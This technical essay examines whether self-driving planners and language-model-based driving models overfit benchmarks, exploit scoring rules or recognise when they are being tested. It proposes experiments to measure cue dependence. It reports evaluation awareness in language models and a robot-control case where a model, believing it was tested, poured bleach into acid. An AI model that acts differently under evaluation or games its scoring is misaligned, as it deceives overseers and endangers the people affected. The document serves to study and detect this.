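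More recent planners also exceed the human total. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports 95.5 for its largest version, 0.7 points above the human total. Its progress score of 93.1 is 5.6 points above the human one, which adds 5.6 × 5/12, or about 2.3 points, to its total. With human progress, it would score about 1.6 points below people. The claim that it drives better than a person on this benchmark therefore depends on treating faster progress as better driving.

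The scoring formula has an even larger role in training this planner. A teacher network with access to camera images from after the moment of planning proposes alternative paths. A program based on the PDMS rules then selects up to four good, clearly different paths for the final planner to imitate. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) also trains on PDMS components, and keeps this objective when it evaluates its planner under NAVSIM v2 rules.

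Kirby and colleagues optimized for progress by adding a second training target, a longer stretch of the human path compressed into the same time, which is equivalent to driving the same route faster. This raised the score on NAVSIM v1 validation scenes from 90.0 to 90.6. On the warm-up set for NAVSIM v2, where the car sometimes starts from a displaced position, the score fell from 39.4 to 37.8. That set has only seven scenes, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

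The engineers also trained the first version longer than the second, because scores on the warm-up set fell with more training. They knew which test they would use for each planner and adjusted its training to match, so the planners did not need to recognize the test.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very wrong. If extreme errors are common enough, optimizing the measure can harm the real goal, because the highest scores come mostly from those errors.

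*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, which Manheim and Garrabrant described in 2018. All four have examples in driving.

In the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the best measured value is partly due to luck. A planner that takes the highest of 64 predicted scores will sometimes pick a path whose score it has overestimated. In *FPD-Drive*, a version of the planner without access to future images scored 94.0 when it chose its own paths and 96.7 when the scoring program chose from the same candidates. Prediction errors therefore lowered its score by 2.7 points. This loss reduces the benefit of having more candidates but needn't make the driving worse.

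In the **extremal** case, the measure tracks the goal over its usual range but stops tracking it when someone pushes the measure beyond that range. Up to a point, a car that makes more progress is more capable, because it doesn't hesitate at every junction. If the result holds up in a larger set, the sped-up training target went past that point on the warm-up scenes.

In a causal failure, the measure and the goal usually occur together, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal (*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, 2020). Planners that detect traffic well tend to have few collisions in NAVSIM. The memory planner also had few, because it slowed down in places that are usually busy. This raised its collision score without giving it any ability to detect pedestrians.

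In the **adversarial** case, someone or something deliberately games the measure. Volkswagen's emissions software is the clearest example involving cars. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, did not expect to observe this effect because its models were not capable enough to plan such a strategy. The driving results in this section can also be explained without deliberate gaming. Gradient descent could produce a driving policy that recognizes tests, with the same outcome as Volkswagen's software, without anyone intending to deceive.

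### Do higher scores carry over to another benchmark?

Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 (p = 0.002) between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. This is the best evidence against a purely Goodhart reading, in which planners raise their NAVSIM scores only by exploiting NAVSIM, because scores gained that way would be a poor guide to their driving elsewhere. The two benchmarks put 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order. Two of the three exceptions involve the cautious SafeDrive, which drops from third to fifth. In the other, DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swap first and second place.

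Eight planners are too few to determine the correlation precisely. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest planners, which rank the same on both benchmarks. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.6.

The correlation also falls when results that Löwens and colleagues list for other planners are included. Adding ReCogDrive (90.8 on NAVSIM, 71.4 on Bench2Drive) and AutoVLA (89.1 and 78.8) reduces it to 0.78. Adding DrivoR (93.7 and 61.0) as well reduces it to 0.51. These extra points are less reliable than those from Wang and colleagues, who accepted only planners that appeared to have the same configuration on both benchmarks. Löwens and colleagues had to adapt DrivoR to Bench2Drive themselves and used simpler training targets for its scoring heads. Still, 0.90 is probably near the top of the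 plausible range for the correlation.

Wang and colleagues also correlated each sub-score with the Bench2Drive Driving Score. Progress had the strongest correlation, at 0.83, and avoiding at-fault collisions the weakest, at 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that last measure, so the scores varied too little for the weak correlation to show that collisions are unimportant.

Only DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 made more progress than the human drivers in NAVSIM, and they are also the two best on Bench2Drive. This weakens the suspicion that planners which make more progress than people are merely exploiting the scoring formula. HUGSIM provides similar evidence. The base version of *FPD-Drive*, which scored 94.9 on NAVSIM, reached 45.1 on HUGSIM without further training, compared with 35.7 for DrivoR. However, it also trained on more data, so its higher score may not be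 due to the scoring formula, and it did worse than DrivoR in the most difficult group of scenarios (28.1 against 32.5).

Adding just the memory planner to the original eight reduces the correlation between the two benchmarks' scores from 0.90 to 0.65. Its NAVSIM score of 91.1 would rank fourth among the nine planners, but its Driving Score of 34.7 would rank last. The high correlation therefore holds among planners that all use information about the traffic, and it might not hold if developers found easier ways to raise the NAVSIM score.

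Researchers normally train a planner separately on each benchmark's data, so the correlation compares designs rather than trained policies. It is good evidence that designs that do well on NAVSIM's real images also tend to do well in CARLA's simulated towns, but it can't show whether any one trained policy would keep the same distance from the car ahead in both.

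## Driving models built on language models

A policy trained only on driving data can learn test cues only from that data. Some newer driving models start from a language model, which was already trained on a lot of text about exams, benchmarks and simulators. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys these systems, which take in camera images and text and output a planned path, often with a written explanation.

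If the language model already has an internal feature that responds to tests, driving training doesn't need to create one. The inherited feature might already distinguish test samples from real ones at the first training step, and it could also respond to cues that the driving data never contained. Learning from scratch to detect blurry rendering wouldn't teach a policy to react to a proving ground, but a general concept of a test could apply to both.

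Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognizing an evaluation, mentioning it in written reasoning, and acting on it, of which only the last is evaluation-conditional behavior.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal distinction between tests and real use in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used it to separate real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. In every model, the probe at its best layer ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random conversation over 70% of the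 time, compared with 50% by chance. Benchmark questions also differ from conversations in style and topic, which may explain part of this result.

At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of test awareness. The probe barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention tests, with rank correlations below 0.19. A model's written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether it distinguishes tests internally.

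### How NVIDIA builds an Alpamayo model

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA turned a vision-language model into a driving model. NVIDIA started with Cosmos-Reason, which it had trained on 3.7 million questions about images and video to teach it physical common sense. Some of the driving examples in that training included reasoning written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA then added 100,000 driving samples that label important objects and explain the next action. Nothing in this training data conflicts with the concept of a test, so the training probably preserves whatever the original language model had learned about tests.

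The model next learned to output paths from recordings of human driving. Each path has 64 points, with an acceleration and a curvature for each, and the model predicts these 128 numbers one after another, as it would predict words. A smaller network, the action expert, learned to generate the smooth path that the car actually follows. Like a diffusion policy, it refines random noise into a path, here in ten steps:

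$$a_{t+0.1}=a_t+0.1\,v(a_t,o,R)$$

Here aₜ is the unfinished path at stage t, o is the camera and motion input, R is the written reasoning, and v is the change the expert has learned to make.

According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the expert can use everything the matching layer of the language model has stored about the images, the car's motion, the prompt and the written reasoning. A feature that responds to rendered images could therefore change the path without any mention of a test in the written reasoning. During training, NVIDIA stops the expert's error from changing the language model, so the expert can learn to use such a feature if the language model already has it, but can't create one there. Training on recordings of real driving does little to encourage the expert to use one.

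Next, the model learned to explain its decisions from 700,000 video segments with short written explanations. Human and automatic annotators chose each decision from a fixed list, which includes keeping a safe time gap to the vehicle ahead, and then named only the visible factors that led to it. This format excludes remarks that the street looks simulated, so imitating these explanations should make such remarks rarer, but it won't necessarily weaken the feature that prompts them.

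The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. A reasoning model graded the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference, and a rule-based check added 1 to the reward if the explanation matched the planned path. The rest of the reward depended on collisions, jerk and distance from the human path. Training also penalized the model for moving too far from its earlier version, partly to preserve what it had learned in pretraining, which could include the concept of a test.

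This version of the reward judged plans against recorded drives, so it did not score simulated and real driving differently. AlpaGym, by contrast, trains a model inside AlpaSim, with rewards that developers define from NVIDIA's AlpaSim metrics. NVIDIA also uses AlpaSim to evaluate its models. A developer who uses AlpaSim for both purposes trains and tests a model in the same simulator with related measures, and the model may already have a concept of a test that applies to that simulator. NVIDIA says AlpaGym currently supports the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5. The larger Alpamayo 2 Super also went through reinforcement learning, but NVIDIA's introduction to the model doesn't specify the rewards or whether that training used a simulator.

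### Why mentions of tests can become more common

Reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of reasoning common. With a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, the standard form of the method has a simple solution:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\delta/\lambda}$$

Here p₀ is the share of outputs that mention a test before this training, p is the share afterwards, δ is the extra reward these outputs earn, and λ is the strength of the penalty. *Alpamayo-R1* weights its samples somewhat differently, but the formula shows why p₀ matters. If p₀ is zero, p stays at zero whatever the reward, but if the language model already writes about tests occasionally, training can make it do so more often.

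In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental reinforcement learning run. This rise multiplies the odds by 12.7, which in the formula requires a reward advantage of about 2.5λ, or a quarter of a point if λ is 0.1. Reasoning about how a grader will score an answer might earn that advantage directly, or mentions of tests might accompany some other habit that earns it. We can't tell which from the rise alone.

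The reward can also discourage remarks about a test. If such a remark lowers the grade of a driving explanation by one point and λ is 0.5, the share of explanations with such a remark falls from 2% to about 0.3%. But this penalizes the wording of the explanation, and the action expert could still drive differently under test without the remark.

Research from 2026 suggests that training stages other than reinforcement learning can also cause such rises. Heidari and colleagues tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 from successive stages of training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers showing at least a weak sign of test awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. In the smaller model, it rose from 0.5% to 3.7% with supervised fine-tuning and then changed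 little. The probe could already separate tests from conversations in the base models, and did so better after supervised fine-tuning. Training on example answers can therefore strengthen both a model's internal distinction between tests and conversations and the expression of that distinction in its answers, before any reward is used.

Bharadwaj compares the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which have the same base model and training data and differ only in the amount of training. If one mentions tests more often than the other, a difference in training data can't be the reason.

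Alignment training may also contribute to models behaving differently under test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found internal features that had become stronger during this training, many of which responded to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed the feature for such content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This is causal evidence that the feature affects behavior, but suppressing it may also make a model worse at noticing real wrongdoing.

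The prompt can also affect whether a model says it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness of testing in most of the open-weight models it surveyed. Where awareness did occur, it depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was, and it disappeared when the researchers removed instructions to reflect on one's own thinking. Alpamayo 1's system prompt, reproduced in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), contains only instructions to reason about the drive and then produce a path, so the model has little occasion to discuss tests.

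### Language models in control of a robot

The closest evidence on physical control comes from robot arms. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six general-purpose vision-language models on 11 tasks in which a harmless-sounding instruction is dangerous because of something in the scene. In one, the operator asks the robot to put anything that needs to be kept cold in the fridge, but the item on the bench is a Salmonella culture and the fridge is for reagents only. Each task had six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm, all with the same information about the hazard. Unsafe actions rose from 14% of episodes in chat to 47% in the simulator, and only the three open-weight models showed this increase.

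Alt also had another language model check the reasoning for signs that the tested model suspected an evaluation. Among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, it found such signs in 19% of those with a single question and answer and 6% of those with closed-loop control. The tested models rarely remarked that the robot's surroundings were simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic. Crude graphics may therefore be less likely than an implausible task to make a model suspect a test. In early versions of *SayDo*, models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately, so Alt added one or two ordinary tasks before it.

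Almost two-thirds of the episodes with such signs came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of its episodes with signs of suspicion and in 39% of those without. This is a correlation, because Alt did not add or remove the suspicion while keeping the rest of the episode the same. Both suspicion and unsafe behavior also varied greatly between settings:

| Setting, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Reasoning suggests suspicion of a test | Unsafe action |
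|---|---|---|
| Chat about an imagined robot | 61% | 2% |
| Chat as the robot | 43% | 1% |
| Camera image and one answer | 33% | 21% |
| Written plan | 57% | 49% |
| Closed loop, text | 9% | 48% |
| Closed loop, simulator | 29% | 80% |

Many of the episodes with suspicion came from chat, where the model was almost always safe whether or not it mentioned a test. If suspicion had no effect within any setting, the mix of settings alone would make 28% of the episodes with suspicion unsafe, compared with 37% of the others. This gap is almost two-thirds of the observed difference. Differences between tasks may account for some of the rest, since an obvious hazard could lead a model both to mention a test and to refuse.

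Alt warns that if the pattern holds more generally, simulated evaluations will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in deployment, but adds that evaluation awareness did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, DeepSeek's reasoning described the situation as a simulated evaluation in which refusing might be correct. It then concluded that pouring the liquid was probably the expected action, and the model poured bleach into hydrochloric acid. Recognizing a test can thus make a model's behavior safer or less safe, depending on what it infers the test rewards. A driving model might likewise respond to a suspected test by driving more cautiously or by making faster progress.

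The models in *SayDo* had no driving training and controlled a robot arm through commands such as "pick" and "pour". The results are relevant to which habits a driving model might inherit from a language model, but they can't show which of those habits survive driving training.

### Small models, short reasoning and fast control

A single search of a preprint archive found no study of evaluation awareness in a driving model, though the search was too narrow to show that none exists. For now, the effect of driving training on evaluation awareness has to be inferred from how these models work.

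Models that run in a car are likely to be smaller than those in *SayDo*. NVIDIA offers the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for compact models that run on the vehicle's computer. Heidari and colleagues cite earlier work in which evaluation awareness grew with model size, which suggests that a compact model would have a weaker concept of a test. But the smallest models they tested, with 7 billion parameters, already made the distinction, and *Alpamayo-R1* includes a model of that size.

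How a compact model learns from its teacher also affects what it inherits. NVIDIA suggests training it to match either the teacher's outputs or its internal features. If it learns only from the teacher's paths on real recordings, its training data doesn't show how the teacher drives in a simulator, so it can't copy any difference between the teacher's simulated and real driving. Adding simulated scenes would expose it to any such difference, and matching internal features could pass on any feature that distinguishes tests from real driving.

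Driving models also have too little time to reason at length about what an evaluator wants. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to path, while DeepSeek wrote a median of about 2,000 words per episode in Alt's robot simulator. But a driving model can still respond to a cue without such reasoning. The 2021 network from comma measured the distortion in its images without using language.

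Fast control makes some signs of simulation harder to detect than others. *Alpamayo-R1* plans from two seconds of history, so it has little chance to detect that simulated traffic never reacts to the car, but a rendering flaw can be visible in a single frame. If such a flaw activated a feature for being tested, inherited from the language model, the car might stay 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead in the AlpaSim simulator but 1.8 seconds behind on the road. The model could explain both cases as "keep a safe distance to the vehicle ahead", and *Alpamayo-R1*'s consistency check would accept both explanations because it compares the type of maneuver, not the size of the gap.

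## Experiments that separate overfitting from test recognition

If a car stays 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead in a simulator but 1.8 seconds behind on the road, engineers can look for the reason by changing the routes, images, training or scoring one at a time. The possible explanations, which are suite overfitting, artifact shortcuts, domain adaptation and rewarded test recognition, predict different results. Most of these experiments require measuring how much a policy's driving depends on a cue.

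### Measuring cue dependence

Take N driving situations and prepare two inputs for each, oᵢ¹ with the test cue and oᵢ⁰ without it, showing the same road and traffic. The cue dependence D of a policy π is the average difference between its planned actions:

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \pi(o_i^{1})-\pi(o_i^{0})\rVert$$

The action can be a path, a steering angle or a following gap. If the policy plans a gap of 2.2 seconds whenever the cue is present and 1.8 seconds otherwise, D is 0.4 seconds.

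Random variation also makes D positive. If a policy's planned gap varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, two plans for the same input differ by 0.23 seconds on average. Simulators add more variation, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that repeated runs of the same simulated test can produce different outcomes. Engineers should therefore first compute D for pairs of identical inputs, then count only the part of D that exceeds this baseline.

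The next question is whether the difference raises the test score. Let r be the test's scoring program, and let it score both plans in the same situation sᵢ:

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[r(s_i,\pi(o_i^{1}))-r(s_i,\pi(o_i^{0}))\right]$$

In the earlier NAVSIM example, the longer gap gains 0.354 points in scenes where the shorter one brings the car too close, and loses 0.0625 points elsewhere. If the first kind makes up 30% of scenes, G is 0.3 × 0.354 − 0.7 × 0.0625, or about 0.06. The cue then makes the policy drive in a way that scores higher on the test. If D is large but G is zero or negative, the altered images may be confusing the policy. A positive G doesn't prove that the policy is rewarded for recognizing the test, because braking early for weak simulated brakes also raises the score.

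### What each explanation predicts

| Experiment | Suite overfitting | Artifact shortcut | Domain adaptation | Rewarded test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh test suite of the same kind | Score falls | Score holds | Score holds | Score holds, unless the old routes were the cue |
| Probe for the test cue | Either result | Probe succeeds | Probe succeeds | Probe succeeds |
| Same recorded scene, original and re-rendered | Same plan | Plan follows the flaw | Plan suits the simulator's physics | Plan suits the test's scoring |
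| One cue added or removed, traffic fixed | Same plan | Plan changes with the size and direction of the flaw | Plan switches to suit the other physics | Plan switches to suit the other scoring rule |
| Retraining with the cue hidden | Gain on the old suite remains | Road driving improves | One compromise between two kinds of physics | One compromise between two scoring rules |
| Retraining with test and road scored alike | Gain on the old suite remains | D remains | D remains | D disappears |
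| Checkpoints before and after selection | Winner's lead shrinks on fresh routes | D rises if using the flaw raises scores | D rises if adapting raises scores | D rises, but not if the road's scoring rule picks the winner |

These predictions assume a single cause, but a real policy's behavior may have several. In the earlier example, the best gap was 2.5 seconds in the simulator and 1.8 on the road. Weak brakes accounted for 0.3 seconds of the difference and scoring for 0.4. If training reaches the best policy each time, retraining with matched scoring should lower D from 0.7 to 0.3 seconds, while correcting the brakes should lower it to 0.4. Hiding the cue should lower D to zero whether the difference comes from physics, scoring or both, so that experiment alone can't separate them.

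### Fresh suites and probes

A fresh test suite is the easiest experiment to run because it needs no access to the policy's internals. In *Lao Siji*, for example, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted comma's openpilot model to NVIDIA's AlpaSim challenge and used 433 simulated scenes to choose their training recipe, speed rules and final submission. The average score on those scenes rose from 0.377 to 0.907. It also rose on HUGSIM, which they used for neither training nor selection, from 0.182 to 0.460, so the improvement was not confined to the scenes that guided development.

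However, their lead over another planner trained in AlpaSim was 0.133 on the 433 scenes but only 0.003 on HUGSIM, which is well within the margin of error. Some of the larger lead may have come from overfitting, although the two simulators also differ in their scenes and scoring.

HUGSIM also renders reconstructed streets, so a policy that recognized such images could have kept its gain there. NAVSIM is a better check for this because it uses real images. The adapted model's extended score on NAVSIM rose from 80.5 to 88.7, but some of the model's training data came from NAVSIM's training drives, so this test was not fully independent either.

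Probes can show whether a policy has information about the cue. Suppose a network stores two numbers: z₁, which is 1 for simulated images and 0 for real ones, and z₂, the following gap that suits the traffic. The policy's planned gap is

$$g=z_2+k\,z_1$$

A probe that reads z₁ identifies simulated images perfectly whatever the value of k. But D is the absolute value of k, so D is zero if the policy ignores z₁. Networks often keep information they don't use, because training may not penalize them for keeping it. So the probes of Wei and colleagues, and those in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, were not enough on their own to establish that the robot policies used the distinction.

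A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a simple classifier can miss information stored in a complicated form. Engineers can learn more by changing the stored information. If they set z₁ to 0 while the policy receives a simulated image, and the planned gap falls from 2.2 to 1.8 seconds, the policy was using z₁. They still have to check that z₁ doesn't also encode information about the traffic.

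### The same scene, real and re-rendered

The self-driving company Waabi checks its simulator by comparing real drives with digital twins of them. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Tech Brew (2025) that the same software should make the same maneuver, on the same trajectory, in the real world and in simulation. Waabi claims an average realism score of 99.7%. This is the right kind of comparison for finding cue dependence, but a high average could still hide a consistent difference in one kind of scene, such as close following.

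Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DecoupleGS*, gave the planner UniAD real images and re-rendered images of the same scenes. They measured the average displacement error of its plans and the shortest time to collision:

| Images | Displacement error | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| Their own simulator | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
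| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

The displacement error must measure the distance to some reference path rather than D, the distance between the two plans, because it is already 0.76 meters for real images, where D would be zero. If the reference is the same for every row, the plans for RealEngine's images differ from those for real images by at least 1.15 − 0.76 = 0.39 meters on average. For the best simulator, the difference could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.58 meters, because the two plans could be on opposite sides of the reference.

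The changes in time to collision are easier to interpret because every simulator made UniAD's plans more dangerous, the opposite of careful driving under test. UniAD learned from real recordings, so its training could not have rewarded a special reaction to rendered images. Poor perception is the more likely explanation. The team that built the best-scoring simulator ran the comparison on only 25 clips that it selected, so its ranking of simulators needs independent confirmation.

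*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared how a network drove on a real street and in simulation. The network steered a research car at 20 km/h along a 450-meter street in Munich, then drove two simulated copies of the street, one with images reconstructed from a recording of it and the other with CARLA's ordinary graphics. It completed all three runs on the real street and all three with the reconstructed images. With CARLA's graphics, it failed every time after about a fifth of the route.

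Its path also changed with the reconstructed images. About 67% of its positions were outside the study's driving corridor, by an average of 0.49 meters, while none were outside it on the real street. Its steering was smoother in the simulator, with an average jitter of 0.87 radians per second, compared with 1.17 on the real street. This could be better behavior under test, or an effect of steadier images or a simpler vehicle model. Three runs are also very few, since even a policy that failed 63% of the time would complete all three in about 5% of such experiments.

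Two larger studies changed only the simulator's images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compared reconstructed and generated video on 501 scenes and found that four policies kept the same ranking by total incidents. *Instant NuRec* (2026) used five policy configurations to compare a slow and a fast reconstruction method, and the ranking again stayed the same. These results support using either kind of image to rank policies. But both studies compared simulated images only with other simulated images, so a policy that drove more carefully in all simulators could have kept the same rank. NVIDIA argues that its reconstructions closely represent reality near the recorded path, but this doesn't replace a comparison with real images.

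Paired tests should start with single frames, because in closed loop small differences in driving change the policy's later inputs and accumulate, so the scenes no longer match. In *RealEngine* (2025), four planners scored 8 to 13 points lower in closed loop than in open loop on 14 test cases, partly because successive plans were inconsistent.

### Rendering also changes perception

Re-rendering a scene adds a test cue, but it can also make the scene harder to see. If a rendered vehicle looks 10% closer than it is, a policy with a target gap of 1.8 seconds will leave about 2.0 seconds. D is then 0.2 seconds, although the policy applies the same rule to both images.

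Ordinary image compression can affect perception. Goff and colleagues tested a separate network that estimates the car's motion from video, with and without the compression that their world model uses. Compression raised its average error in forward speed from 0.46 to 0.59 meters per second (28%), but raised its error in the position of lane lines by only 1%. Compression might therefore change how closely a car follows the vehicle ahead without changing how well it stays centered in its lane, even if training never rewarded the policy for recognizing a test.

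*RECAST* (2026) kept the planner and another vehicle's motion fixed, but changed how that vehicle was rendered. This changed the planner's closed-loop results, so an engineer who saw only the final scores could blame the planner for a fault in the images.

One way to isolate the effect of perception is to bypass it. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) reran 50 road clips of following and cut-in situations with the same onboard software. In one version, the software received the objects detected on the real drive, while in the other it detected them in rendered images. Both versions used simulated traffic and vehicle dynamics, so the difference between them came from the images and the perception software. The paper reports that this difference was small compared with the distance driven, which averaged 110 meters for following and 180 meters for cut-ins.

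*MILER* (2026) used the same idea with two different vehicles. When both received identical bird's-eye maps, their speeds differed by only 0.15 meters per second on average. When each built its own map, they behaved much less alike. The experiment shows how much of a difference in behavior can come from perception, but it did not test for simulator recognition.

Bypassing the cameras also removes any visual test cue, so it can't show whether the policy responds to one. To test this, engineers can add a faint rendering flaw to real images and compare its effect with that of an equally strong disturbance that doesn't resemble a simulator, such as camera noise. They should also check that the policy or a separate detector estimates the same distance to the vehicle ahead in both cases. If the policy leaves a longer gap to that vehicle only with the rendering flaw, poor visibility is an unlikely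 explanation.

Changing the direction of the simulator's distortion helps to identify an artifact shortcut. A policy like comma's 2021 "cheaters" would steer left or right depending on that direction, while one that merely recognized the simulator would respond the same way to both.

Better tools now exist for building such pairs. *DrivIng* (2026) pairs each frame of its real drives with a CARLA copy that replaces every recorded vehicle with a similar model. *OmniDreams* can change the weather or time of day in a generated scene while keeping the road layout and distant background visually stable. But rain and darkness are reasons to drive differently, so a change in following distance would not by itself show that the policy had recognized a test.

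### How many runs an experiment needs

Failures are rare, so experiments that count them need many runs. Suppose a policy fails in 1.0% of runs with the cue and 1.5% without it. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent runs in each condition is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.0247}{0.005^2}\approx 7{,}700$$

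Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the required chance of detection. The whole experiment needs about 15,400 runs.

Matched scenes need fewer because the same difficult junction appears in both conditions. Scenes where the policy fails both times, or neither time, don't help to show which condition is safer. Suppose it fails in both versions of 0.9% of scenes, only with the cue in 0.1%, and only without it in 0.6%. The failure rates are still 1.0% and 1.5%, but the results differ in only 0.7% of scenes:

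$$n_{\text{pairs}}\approx\frac{7.84\times 0.007}{0.005^2}\approx 2{,}200$$

This is about 4,400 runs in total. If failures in the two versions were unrelated, the results would differ in about 2.5% of scenes, and matching would not reduce the number of runs needed.

Measuring the planned gap requires far fewer scenes than counting crashes, and using matched pairs of scenes reduces the number further. Suppose gaps vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, and the cue changes them by 0.1 seconds on average. Unmatched tests then need about 1,000 scenes per condition. If the difference within each pair has a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, about 125 pairs are enough.

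Repeating a scene usually provides less information than adding a new one. *Instant NuRec* ran 140 scenes six times each, for a total of 840 runs per policy and method. If half of the variation in results came from differences between scenes, those runs would provide only as much information as 840/(1 + 5 × 0.5) = 240 independent runs.

Gao and colleagues also accounted for variation in training. Comparing policies scene by scene, they estimated that the smallest difference in average score they could reliably detect with their 433 scenes was 0.034 with one training run and 0.020 with three. An experiment on test recognition also needs several training runs, because a single policy could have developed its reaction to the cue by chance.

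### Changing the training and the selection

Paired scenes show how a finished policy behaves, but not why it learned to behave that way. To find out whether scoring caused the difference, engineers have to retrain the policy with one condition changed.

Hiding the cues that distinguish simulation from the road tests whether the policy's behavior depends on them. One way is to pass both simulated and real images through the same lossy compressor, during training and on the road, until a classifier can no longer separate them. If 30% of the data is simulated and the best gap is 2.5 seconds in simulation and 1.8 seconds on the road, the policy should then keep a gap of about 2.0 seconds in both, whether the best gaps differ because of physics or scoring. When Wei and colleagues hid a visual difference between simulators with different physics, the policy succeeded less often, as domain adaptation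 theory predicts.

Retraining with matched scoring is the most direct test. A good candidate is the version of *SimScale* that applies its imitation loss only to real images. Researchers could train a copy without that loss, so that training scored real and rendered images the same way, and measure D for each planner on matched scenes. If D were 0.4 seconds for the original and zero for the copy, the unequal losses would be the likely cause. The copy might also drive worse overall, so researchers could not identify the cause from its test score alone.

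Testing whether checkpoint selection favors cue-dependent policies requires a separate experiment. Engineers could measure D and the simulation score for every saved checkpoint, not just the winner. If the correlation between them is only 0.1, engineers would need about 780 independent checkpoints for an 80% chance of detecting it. In practice they would need more, because neighboring checkpoints from one training run are often similar. They could then choose winners again from the same set using the scoring rule used on the road. If the preference for cue-dependent checkpoints disappeared, the difference in scoring would explain that preference.

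*DREAM* (2026) tested the same robot policies in a simulated reconstruction of a scene and on a real robot, with matching object positions and the same definition of success. Simulated and real success rates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, though the simulated rates were lower overall. The study compared only three policy designs, so the correlations are imprecise. A similar test of driving policies would also need to compare actions, because two policies can succeed equally often while keeping different following gaps.

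### Which remedy fits which cause

**Hidden test suites** address suite overfitting, because developers have less opportunity to tune a policy to routes they can't see. New routes also remove familiar places as a cue that the policy is being tested, but the simulator's graphics remain a cue. A hidden suite can still be easy to pass without watching traffic, a weakness that Löwens and colleagues found in NAVSIM.

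**Varied rendering** mainly addresses artifact shortcuts, by adding random flaws that don't reveal the right action. To weaken test recognition, developers must also add similar flaws to real images. In the earlier calculation, a feature active in 80% of simulated samples and 20% of real ones had a gradient of 0.25. If added flaws make the feature active in 60% of real samples, the gradient falls to about 0.08.

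**Limiting the information in the features**, as openpilot does, can also stop a policy from using an artifact. It can weaken test recognition if the lost information includes the cue. But it may remove details of the road, or information that the policy needs to adapt to different physics.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* targets the difference in behavior more directly, with a training loss similar to D that penalizes any difference between the plan for a real image and the plan for a matching drawing. Feng and colleagues match features instead of plans. Either method can lower D even if the policy repeats a bad habit from the simulator on the road, so a low D is useful only if the policy also drives well there.

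**Matched scoring**, which judges simulated and road driving by the same rules, addresses only test recognition that training rewards. Developers can apply the simulator's rules to recorded road drives, or add the standard used on the road to the simulated reward. Hiding the cue that identifies the test leaves the two sets of rules in conflict, as randomizing the inputs did in Ofria's experiment.

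Domain adaptation may not need a remedy if the policy drives well on the road. The simulated test can still be misleading, because a longer gap chosen for weak simulated brakes is poor evidence of the gap the car will keep in traffic. Correcting the simulator's brakes fixes this without removing a cue that helps the policy drive.
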